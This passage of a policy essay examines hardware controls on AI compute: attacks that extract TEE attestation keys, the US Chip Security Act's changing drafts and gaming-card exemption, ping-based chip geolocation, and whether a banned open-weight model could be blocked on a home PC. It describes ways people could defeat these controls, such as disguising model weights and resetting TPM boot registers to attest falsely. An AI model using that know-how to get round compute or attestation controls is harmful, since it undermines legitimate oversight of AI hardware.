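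Rohlf also pointed out that a determined buyer would use any sufficiently powerful chips that lacked such a mechanism. The comparison with copy protection is weaker in one respect, because unlocking one chip, unlike copying one film, benefits only its owner. A scheme that failed on 1 per cent of chips might still limit the largest training runs, provided the flaw didn't spread to the rest.

### Keys for less than $1,000

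*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, showed that physical access can defeat current TEEs. An attacker who places a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard can recover attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, and that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. An attacker could run a customer's AI work without any protection while the attestation still appeared valid.

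*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes but also requires control of the core of the server's operating system. The server's owner normally has that control already, while an outside thief might find it difficult to get. The attack is therefore a greater threat to official checks on owners than to the hospital, which can at least choose a cloud company with guarded buildings and a reputation to protect.

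The finding is awkward for Nvidia, whose white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against devices that intercept memory traffic as a goal, although it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The weakness was in other companies' processors, but Nvidia's system can't work securely without them.

The attack took keys from the main processors, not the GPU, so it wouldn't by itself remove a licence check built into the GPU. It would do more damage to monitoring in a TEE and to any count of work that relies on reports from the main processor. Physical access isn't always necessary. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2023 software attack that defeated AMD's protection against tampering and a flaw, found by Google in early 2025, in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code.

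### Seals, inspectors and open designs

Some designers of these schemes don't expect to make chips tamper-proof. CNAS distinguishes between owners who would spend little on an attack, those who would spend a lot but need to keep it secret, and those who don't care who finds out. Tamper evidence is aimed mainly at the second group. A seal or casing would let a visiting inspector quickly see that someone had opened a server, even if it couldn't prevent the attack. An attack that costs $1,000 in parts becomes much more expensive if discovery means losing access to new chips.

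O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that react to a break-in, for cases where the chips' owner is openly hostile. A fine mesh of wires or a radio signal could detect the intrusion, after which the chip would erase its keys or even destroy itself. AI chips are hard to enclose because they produce a lot of heat and need repairs. False alarms would also be expensive. If each chip's enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day.

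Inspections are feasible when the chips are in a few hundred large buildings whose owners have agreed to them. Whatever laws apply, inspections would be far harder to arrange for graphics cards in private homes, and a broken seal accomplishes nothing if no inspector sees it.

Open designs address a different fear, that the manufacturer or a government has hidden something in the chip. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials listen to encrypted phone calls. O'Gara and colleagues write that it failed because of privacy objections and technical weaknesses, and warn that similar proposals may meet the same response.

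Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in this way. Publishing the software helps, but an auditor must also trust the chip that measures it. For Nvidia's GPUs, auditors must currently rely largely on the company's own statements. Gu and colleagues found that only one component of the confidential computing system, a driver, was open source. They also found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations differed on which processor inside the H100 produces the attestation report, and they couldn't determine which was right.

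## The Chip Security Act and whether it reaches gaming cards

The US Congress is close to requiring something like the location check described above. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether AI chips sold abroad have been smuggled to China or another prohibited destination. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the bill in the House of Representatives. Its first version also covered some gaming cards, but later versions leave them out, which shows how a few words in a legal definition can decide whether a rule for data centres reaches home computers.

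### Why the first version covered gaming cards

The bill takes its list of products from US export controls. Category 3A090 covers powerful chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, including graphics cards. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in October 2023, a chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is in 3A090 even if its maker sells it for games. Chips sold for data centres can qualify with lower scores.

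Nvidia's advertised AI speeds for its RTX 50 cards include the gain from a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The export rules exclude that gain, so the speeds counted under them are half the advertised ones.

| Card | Trillion operations a second, without the shortcut | Bits per number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 661 | 8 | 5,288 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,676 | 4 | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D (for China) | 1,187.5 | 4 | 4,750 |
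| RTX 5080 | 900.5 | 4 | 3,602 |

The RTX 5090 D falls 50 points short of the threshold, which explains why Nvidia cut its AI performance by the amount it did. The RTX 5080 is well below the threshold, but a successor a third faster would reach it. Unless somebody raises the threshold, it will eventually cover ordinary cards as well as the one or two luxury cards it covers now.

The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes exceptions that allow some shipments of listed products without an individual licence, in some cases after the exporter has notified the Commerce Department.

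The bill of May 2025 used these export categories without excluding consumer products. Starting 180 days after enactment, a German shop importing RTX 5090s could have bought only cards with some form of location verification, even if its customers were gamers with no connection to China or AI research.

### How the wording changed

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, defined a "chip security mechanism" as almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Later versions list acceptable methods and give the Commerce Department more time.

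| Version | What the check must establish | Deadline after enactment | Accepted methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | Where the product is | 180 days | Any mechanism that verifies location |
| Drafts, July and August 2025 | Where the product is | One year | Inspections, company certifications, timed signals or another approved method |
| Committee text, March 2026 | Whether the product has been diverted illegally | One year | A similar choice, including inspections and timed signals |
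| Proposed amendment, June 2026 | Whether the product has been diverted illegally | One year | Inspections, company attestations, timed signals or another approved method |

The "attestations" in the last row are a company's periodic assurances that it can account for its chips. They don't have to involve any signature from the hardware.

The most important change for owners of home computers appeared in the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July. It stated that nothing in the Act directed the Commerce Department to require security mechanisms for products "not marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the June text, went further by writing the exemption into the definition of covered products. That definition excludes anything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center",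 as well as ordinary processors and network switches. The department must keep revising the list of covered products to include only data-centre products, so officials can narrow the list but not extend it to gaming cards.

Under that wording the RTX 5090 would be exempt, because Nvidia designs and sells it for gamers. It would still need any export licence that existing rules require. The server version of the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same chip design but would be covered, so the boundary depends on how a company markets a product as well as what it can do.

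The May 2025 bill also required officials to study two more intrusive methods: checking what kind of work a chip is doing ("workload verification"), and changing how a chip functions after someone has acquired it illegally, which could include disabling it. Neither appears in the clean draft from August, Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, or in the June 2026 amendment. Requiring workload verification, rather than only a study of it, would have brought the bill much closer to regulating what people compute.

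The newer drafts do not rule out kill switches. Under these drafts, nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area). But the clause doesn't forbid the department to require a kill switch under some other law, and the June amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The exemption for gaming cards is stronger because it is in the definition as well as in this clause.

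The later texts also require less of chip companies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) pointed out that the department must complete its first assessment of better mechanisms within two years and then has up to two more years to require them. The 2025 drafts obliged the department to require the improvements it identified, but the March 2026 text only permits it to. Under the March text, the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips that fail the check. Under Huizenga's June amendment, the rule "may include" one, so the department could require a check without making companies report the failures.

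### What supporters wanted to cover

Supporters have argued for the bill mainly as a way to keep AI chips from China's military. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast called for confidence that exported chips wouldn't end up with the Chinese military. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, described technical measures by makers of advanced chips to detect and prevent smuggling. Neither argument requires location checks on gaming PCs, and the narrower scope came from the bill's sponsor.

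The 2025 drafts also contained a commercial argument that the United States might allow larger shipments to friendly countries, with fewer delays, if officials could detect smuggling more easily. That benefit also applies mainly to companies ordering thousands of chips for data centres.

Smugglers can exploit the exemption by buying gaming cards instead. This is practical, since the assembly lines reported in 2023 rebuilt gaming cards for data centres. Under the June wording, rebuilding a card in China wouldn't change how Nvidia had designed and marketed it. If a government found many such cards in Chinese data centres, it would have a reason to reconsider the exemption, even though a change would mostly affect ordinary customers.

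### Cards sold and used in the United States

Every version of the bill applies its main duty to exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The duty therefore doesn't cover an RTX 5090 bought from an American shop and used at home in Ohio, although the May 2025 version might have covered the same card if the customer was in Germany. The June amendment adds that nothing in it directs the department to apply the requirements to covered products in the United States, so even a data-centre chip in an American university falls outside the duty.

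That legal limit doesn't guarantee that American chips would lack the technology. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that companies sell the same chips at home and in allied countries. A manufacturer might prefer to make one version for everyone. However, the June amendment says it doesn't direct the department to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware. If the check is only software or firmware, the manufacturer can more easily leave it out of products for the American market.

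### The bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

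Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Their chances improved in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

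The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures that day. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Negotiators had not yet released the package when Faisal wrote on 4 December, so the Act was close to passing but not law.

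The measure could still be dropped from the defence bill. Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from the previous year's bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. Huizenga offered the June text as an amendment to the defence bill, but the negotiators may choose different wording, which could change or remove the exemption for gaming cards. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, described part of their purpose more broadly than the June text does, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

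### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

One method the bill accepts is "ping-based location verification", which is the timed challenge described earlier, sent from a server the bill calls a landmark.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the outward journey took at most 5 milliseconds on average. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, and nothing travels faster, so the greatest possible distance is

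300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

The limit is about 1,000 kilometres at the slower speed of light in optical fibre, but the larger figure is safer because radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. The real distance is usually well below either figure, since cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its answer.

A reply within 10 milliseconds to a landmark server in Singapore would be enough to show that a chip licensed for use there was not in mainland China. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal would need over 13 milliseconds for the round trip, even at the speed of light.

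A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,500 kilometres, a range that includes much of China, or it could be in Singapore behind a congested network. The check has failed to confirm that the chip is where it should be, and someone has to find out why. The June amendment gives companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before any reporting duty applies, which makes sense if many failures will have innocent causes.

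Several landmarks can narrow the area. If one reply puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and another puts it within 500 kilometres of Bangkok, it must be where the two circles overlap. Even then, a copied key could make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore.

The reply doesn't show what software the chip is running. A graphics card drawing a game and one running a language model would send the same kind of reply. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in Shanghai can rent a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, and every chip there will pass. Another bill in the package deals with that kind of remote access.

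Adding this check to a home graphics card would reveal the owner's approximate region. That would be a modest intrusion compared with what websites already infer from internet addresses. The check would become a means of control only if the card or some online service refused to work when the check failed.

### Would it catch smugglers?

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. These give a minimum for the number of smuggled chips, but the total depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

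Tavenner was interviewing Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues had assessed five ways of locating exported chips: in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and geolocation by timed signals met all four criteria.

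They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. This is good evidence that timing is a cheaper way to detect diverted chips, but it doesn't show how much smuggling timing would prevent. Feldgoise expected location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but said nobody could know exactly how much smuggling that would deter. CSET would reserve physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

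The June amendment is less demanding than CSET, because it would also accept a trusted company's periodic assurance that all its chips are accounted for. Rehman had also found a weakness in the inspections, which the March text calls "periodic" but doesn't require to be unannounced. A data centre that knows when inspectors will arrive can move chips out, or borrow some to replace those it has sold.

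### Industry's objections

Rehman assumes that the bill's deadlines were lengthened because of industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies. Several other provisions also seem to address manufacturers' complaints. The June amendment requires officials to analyse costs before they issue the final rule, and to study effects on chips' performance before they require any improved mechanism. It also lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they burden American companies too heavily and other export powers can't deal with foreign competitors.

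Those concerns are reasonable, because a customer who dislikes being tracked may buy Chinese chips instead. It is harder to argue that the technology is impossible. In November 2026 Newsroom America summarised an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Foster the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, despite the industry's opposition. A private conversation isn't strong evidence, but Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's side. On 30 November, according to Faisal, Nvidia said that companies renting out its chips from outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. A year earlier it had emphasised that customers would install that software by choice.

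The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a different objection, that any tracking mechanism gives attackers a new target. Someone who broke into it might learn where the US government keeps its most sensitive computers, or use it to disable them. Software that only signs a challenge is a smaller risk than software that can accept an order to change how the chip works. The May 2025 bill included the second kind among the ideas officials would study, but later drafts dropped it. Huizenga also weakened a related safeguard, which in 2025 referred to mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity and in June 2026 referred only to those that "meaningfully undermine" it.

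### The comparison with the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which O'Gara and colleagues cited as a warning, is the best-known American attempt to build a function for the government into commercial hardware. The White House announced it in 1993. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls, but two government agencies would each have held half of each chip's key, so that officials with legal authority could combine the halves and listen.

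Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that the checksum protecting this block was only 16 bits long. With about 65,000 guesses, a user could find a false block that the receiving chip would accept, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. Officials would have been able to tap only people who weren't trying to evade surveillance. Few customers bought the phones, and the government gave up the plan.

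Like Clipper, the Chip Security Act gives officials a use for hardware that someone else has paid for, and creates a risk that a shared flaw would expose many customers at once. Foreign buyers may also react as Clipper's critics did. But Clipper was designed to let the government listen to private calls, whereas the June amendment is concerned only with whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A company could even comply by letting inspectors count its chips, without adding any function to the hardware.

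The comparison would fit better if a later law restored workload verification or remote changes to a chip's functions, because those powers would concern what owners do with their chips. If that law also covered graphics cards in American homes, it would remove both limits that now keep the woman in Ohio outside the bill.

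## What it would take to stop a home computer running a banned AI model

Suppose a government bans an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters because criminals have used it to break into hospital networks. A woman downloaded the model before the ban and still has it on her gaming PC. Could attestation, licensing or any other measure proposed for data centres stop her from using it?

The model has 30 billion parameters. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, which would make it 60 gigabytes, too big for any gaming card. Her copy is compressed to 4 bits per weight, which brings it down to 15 gigabytes. It fits on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves about 9 for the text she is working on. It took 20 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection.

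The software that runs a banned AI model on a home computer is free and works offline, so nobody has to approve the user's requests to the model.

### Why a list of banned files would fail

The government could publish the hash of the banned file and require Windows to delete any file that matched, but this would catch little besides exact copies.

Compression to 4 bits replaces each weight with one of 16 whole numbers, such as those from −8 to 7, and stores a step size for converting them back. Two people who choose slightly different step sizes get different files.

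| Original weight | Stored with step 0.10 | Restored | Stored with step 0.12 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.24 |
| −0.71 | −7 | −0.70 | −6 | −0.72 |
| 0.48 | 5 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.48 |

The two versions would behave much alike but have unrelated hashes. A hobbyist can also change the hash by training the model a little more on one gaming card.

A better scanner would compare the weights themselves. Compressed and lightly retrained copies stay close to the original, so the scanner could probably recognise them by measuring the resemblance. It might also flag legal models, since developers often build several models from the same parent. To disguise a banned model, the owner could reorder the units within a layer of the network and rearrange the connecting weights to match, which would move the weights around in the file without changing the model's answers. Even if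 the scanner could undo the reordering, she could keep the file encrypted until she needed it.

A scanner that looked for banned AI models would have to read people's private files. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. It dropped the plan the following year after privacy campaigners objected. Hardly anyone defends such images, but many more people would defend a banned AI model.

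### Services that refuse the PC

The government could avoid searching for a banned model by ordering banks, game publishers and other services to turn away PCs that couldn't prove they were free of it. But a PC with the model on it would still pass Windows baseline protection, which doesn't check ordinary applications or the data files they open.

Windows would need to keep a trustworthy record of which models a PC had loaded, and it would have the same problems recognizing models as the scanner. Services would then receive either a list of the models people had used at home or Microsoft's verdict on that list.

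She could avoid even this without lying. A TPM's boot registers reset when the computer restarts, so she could run the model under Linux in the evening, restart into Windows in the morning and honestly attest that no banned model was loaded. CachyOS users already have to switch kernels in a similar way to play protected games. She could also keep an old PC for the model and never connect it to the internet. If she was willing to lie, Garrett's $20 method of presenting a false quote might work too.

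A banned model can run on a home computer without a server, so online services that refuse to deal with that computer can only deprive its owner of other things she wants. If she banks on her phone and doesn't play online games, she has little to lose. Someone whose only computer is a work laptop has more to lose, but the employer can already control that laptop.

The services would also need a reason to take part. A game publisher turns away modified PCs because cheats drive away paying customers, but a bank gains nothing by turning away a customer who runs a banned model. The government would have to compel banks to do so, and some people would lose access to their accounts because of faulty TPMs.

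### An operating system that runs only approved programs

Windows can already refuse to run programs that nobody has approved. On company PCs, administrators can use App Control for Business, which grew out of Device Guard, to write a policy that identifies acceptable programs by signing certificate, hash, location or other attributes. Windows checks the policy before loading a program or driver, and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. If the administrator signs the policy, even someone with administrator rights on the PC can't simply delete it.

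Home users have two simpler controls. Smart App Control uses a Microsoft cloud service to check whether a program is likely to be safe, and blocks unrecognised programs unless they have a valid signature. S mode, which comes on some cheaper laptops, allows only apps from Microsoft's store. Owners can turn off either one.

All these controls allow or block programs, but the banned model is a file of numbers, and the program that loads it also loads thousands of legal models. To block that model without blocking the others, Windows would have to allow only AI programs that checked each model against an official list. It would also have to restrict Python, the language most AI researchers use, because Windows doesn't normally check the scripts Python runs. Web browsers would need limits too, since a web page can run a small language model on the visitor's graphics card.

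Apple's phones come closer to this kind of control than PCs do. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) cites the iPhone as hardware that prevents people from installing unauthorised applications. Yet Apple's store offers apps that run downloaded language models, so locking a device keeps a model out only if the company that approves the apps chooses to block it. Apple also lets people run apps they have written themselves, for seven days at a time with a free account. A rule for PCs would need a similar exception for everyone who writes software, which people could use to run a banned model.

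PC owners can currently avoid these controls by leaving them off or installing Linux. Preventing this would mean stopping owners from turning off Secure Boot or adding their own keys.

### A graphics card that needs a licence

A licence check in the graphics card, like the offline licences proposed for data-centre chips, would work under any operating system. No gaming card has one. Adding one would require new cards or a firmware update that owners agreed to install.

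Neither the licence's meter nor a workload detector could distinguish the banned model from a legal one with the same design. The issuer would have to find out some other way that the owner had the model, and could then punish her only by refusing to renew the licence for the whole card.

People who don't run banned models would need licences too. If 100 million gaming PCs renewed their licences every month and one renewal in a thousand failed, 100,000 innocent people a month would be left with extremely slow computers.

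A more selective design would be a chip that can run only particular models. In the extreme case, the manufacturer would build the model's weights into the circuitry. Gloria Z considered this for data centres and thought it unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because developers change their models often. It would suit a gaming card even less, since the card also has to render games that haven't been made yet.

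The owner could keep her old graphics card, or manage without one. An ordinary PC with two channels of DDR5 memory can read about 90 gigabytes a second. If the main processor has to read all 15 gigabytes of the model's weights for each token, it can produce at most six tokens a second, which is roughly reading speed. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. A version that used 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time would need to read 1.5 gigabytes, and the same PC could in principle reach 60 tokens a second. Licensing only graphics cards would therefore leave the model quite usable, so the government would have to license main processors as well.

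### A rule for every computer sold

A law could require all new hardware to combine these measures. Every computer would start only approved operating systems, which would run only approved programs, which would load only approved models. Games consoles already enforce the first two rules, but they are poor substitutes for the computers people use to write software and do research.

Legislators have considered putting compulsory checks into devices for another purpose. Kyrylenko (2026), writing in the conservative magazine The New American, reported that an AI bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would order a federal study of age verification built into devices or operating systems. The study would cover what data such a system would need and whether hardware or software would have to change, including on devices already in use. The study itself would not require any checks, and an age check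 would not detect AI models, but a government that already required one check in every device could more easily add another.

Old computers would be the biggest gap in the law. Many people kept their Windows 10 PCs after Microsoft stopped supporting the operating system. Unless the government bought back old machines or made them illegal, an owner could keep using one until it broke and then buy another second-hand.

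Supporters of a ban could fairly reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Websites would take the model down, companies would stop building on it, and most people wouldn't keep an old PC for one chatbot when legal ones were nearly as good. But an ordinary law against distributing the model would achieve most of that without changing anyone's computer. New hardware rules would help mainly against people determined enough to keep a copy, who are also the most likely to find a way round them.

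If even a few users could do enormous harm with a banned model, a government would have a much stronger motive for intrusive rules, but gaps in those rules would be harder to accept. A ban that stopped 99 per cent of people from pirating a film would please a film studio, but the same success rate would not be enough if the model could help one of the remaining 1 per cent start an epidemic.

### A bill that would ban possession

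In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is closer to this hypothetical ban than any of the chip bills. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Its definition includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That matters for open-weight models, which anyone with the right skills can modify.

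Another prohibition in the bill would bar anyone from possessing, developing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

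Read literally, that wording could cover the woman's copy of the hospital-hacking model, even if she never shared it or used it for a crime. The sponsors probably had companies in mind. But Reason points out that, by the sponsors' own account, today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research, so the prohibition wouldn't be limited to future models.

The bill's separate pause on advanced AI is less likely to affect her. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explained. A common estimate for training is six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the developer trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, the total was

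6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10^24

or about a quarter of the threshold. A home-sized model can therefore escape a limit based on training and still fall under one based on what it can do.

According to these reports, the bill relies on criminal penalties, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and charters for companies that build or sell advanced AI. The reports do not describe any check built into computers. The police would presumably find a banned model much the way they find other illegal files, by searching a computer they already had grounds to seize.

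Sanders had taken a different approach in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against the dangers of AI. Officials could enforce the halt by inspecting building sites, and it would place no requirements on people with PCs.

The possession ban might also face a free speech challenge in the United States under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argued that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. If so, the woman would have a weaker claim to her 15-gigabyte file than a researcher would have to a paper explaining how to make one. They also argued that restricting the open release of models would be a prior restraint, an official barrier to speech before it is published,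 and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar spoke of a narrower "skinny bill" against AI systems that build better AI systems. It would target the leading laboratories more directly.

### Has anyone proposed checking home PCs?

Nobody appears to have proposed using attestation on PCs to control which AI models people run at home. The research proposals concern data-centre chips. CNAS cites the iPhone and the use of TPMs against cheating in games, but only as evidence that hardware controls can work in commercial products.

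The idea appears mainly as a warning. In *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, a short newsletter prompted by a Hacker News discussion, Patel feared that regulators or large companies would start to require attestation for "trusted" AI. People could then do approved work only on certified chips, which would give a few manufacturers lasting power over the industry. Patel offered no evidence that anyone was planning this.

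Even without a ban, remote attestation could plausibly limit where local AI is useful while leaving people free to run it. To protect patients' records, a hospital might accept a medical summary only if an attested server had produced it. A doctor could still run an open model on her own PC, but she couldn't use its summaries at work. A custom Linux kernel is limited in a similar way, since it still works but can't start Fortnite.

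### The case for stopping at the data centre

Several prominent proposals for regulating AI through its hardware deliberately leave out home computers. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that data-centre chips occasionally save a record of the weights in memory, so that inspectors could later check what the chips' owners had been training. Shavit designed the system not to restrict consumer devices. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing as one of their safeguards.

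Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested a way to stop industrial AI chips in an emergency in his 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. The chips would stop unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't switch off one owner's chips and leave another's running. His proposal excluded consumer hardware.

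Draft treaties usually decide which computers to regulate by their computing power. In 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent superintelligence that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 on the scale used for export controls, and an RTX 5090, the most powerful gaming card, scores 6,704. The limit therefore equals about 38 RTX 5090s, and hardly any household has close to that much computing power.

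Drawing the line there makes technical sense because home PCs are too slow to train large models. The RTX 5090 can do about 419 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At full speed, one card would need more than 200 years to train the 30-billion-parameter model. Large training runs need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a building to house them, all of which inspectors can find. Leaving out home PCs therefore weakens such a scheme very little and spares hundreds of millions of people from being monitored.

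But the same arithmetic shows why these schemes can't help once a model is public. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from this one needs 60 trillion operations, which the card can do in about a seventh of a second. Limits on data centres can prevent someone from making a dangerous model, and a rule on publication can prevent its release, but neither affects copies that people already have.

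### Whether the limits would hold

The main objection to confining controls to data centres is that the line between hardware that needs controlling and hardware that doesn't will move. CNAS argues that as chips and algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach a given capability, so export controls have to keep expanding to have the same effect. Export controls already cover some gaming cards.

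Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, work that now takes 38 gaming cards would fit on one in about three and a half years, even if the cards did not improve. A fixed limit of 16 H100s would then allow far more capable systems than intended, while a limit lowered to keep pace would eventually cover a single gaming PC.

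The MIRI draft tries to deal with this by also restricting research, including work on more efficient training. If the methods stopped improving, the threshold could stay where it was. That would protect home users from monitoring, but it would mean controlling what scientists may study and publish. Mark and Scher call government classification of AI research a "classic prior restraint", although they see an administrative precedent in the Atomic Energy Act, the law under which the United States keeps nuclear weapons research secret.

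Open-weight models make the problem more urgent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Models of that class are generally too big for a gaming PC. Even at 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which requires 21 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. But if smaller models keep improving, a home computer may in a few years be able to run a model with the abilities that worry governments this year and now require a data centre.

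Distributed training could also weaken the limits. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on groups of H100s spread over three continents. This would be much harder on home PCs. Ten thousand RTX 5090s at 30 per cent of full speed could do the arithmetic for the 30-billion-parameter model in about 25 days. But standard training methods need several hundred gigabytes of memory for a model that size, so many cards would have to share each copy and exchange data constantly. Even sending one full set of 4-bit updates over a 20-megabit home connection would take an hour and 40 minutes. Better compression and less frequent updates would help, so a treaty that counted only the chips in one building might miss a large volunteer project in future. For now, a developer hiding from inspectors would do better with several small data centres.

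Critics conclude that limits on data centres will lead to the monitoring of homes. CNAS gave this fear some support when it warned that, without export controls, preventing malicious use of AI could require an "intrusive surveillance regime" that would harm democratic values. But it recommended mechanisms in data-centre chips as a way to avoid such a regime. Those mechanisms can delay the need for one only while dangerous AI requires a data centre. If that changes, preventing malicious use could again require intrusive surveillance.

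Some supporters of regulation already regard that outcome as a defeat. Gloria Z counts the erosion of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst ways that governance could fail. A government could also spend the time on defences that work whatever is on people's PCs, such as repairing the hospital networks that the banned model was used to attack. Sastry and colleagues recommended regular reviews of which hardware the rules should cover. Officials could use these reviews to exempt chips that had turned out to be harmless, but if dangerous models kept shrinking, they would face pressure to add home computers.
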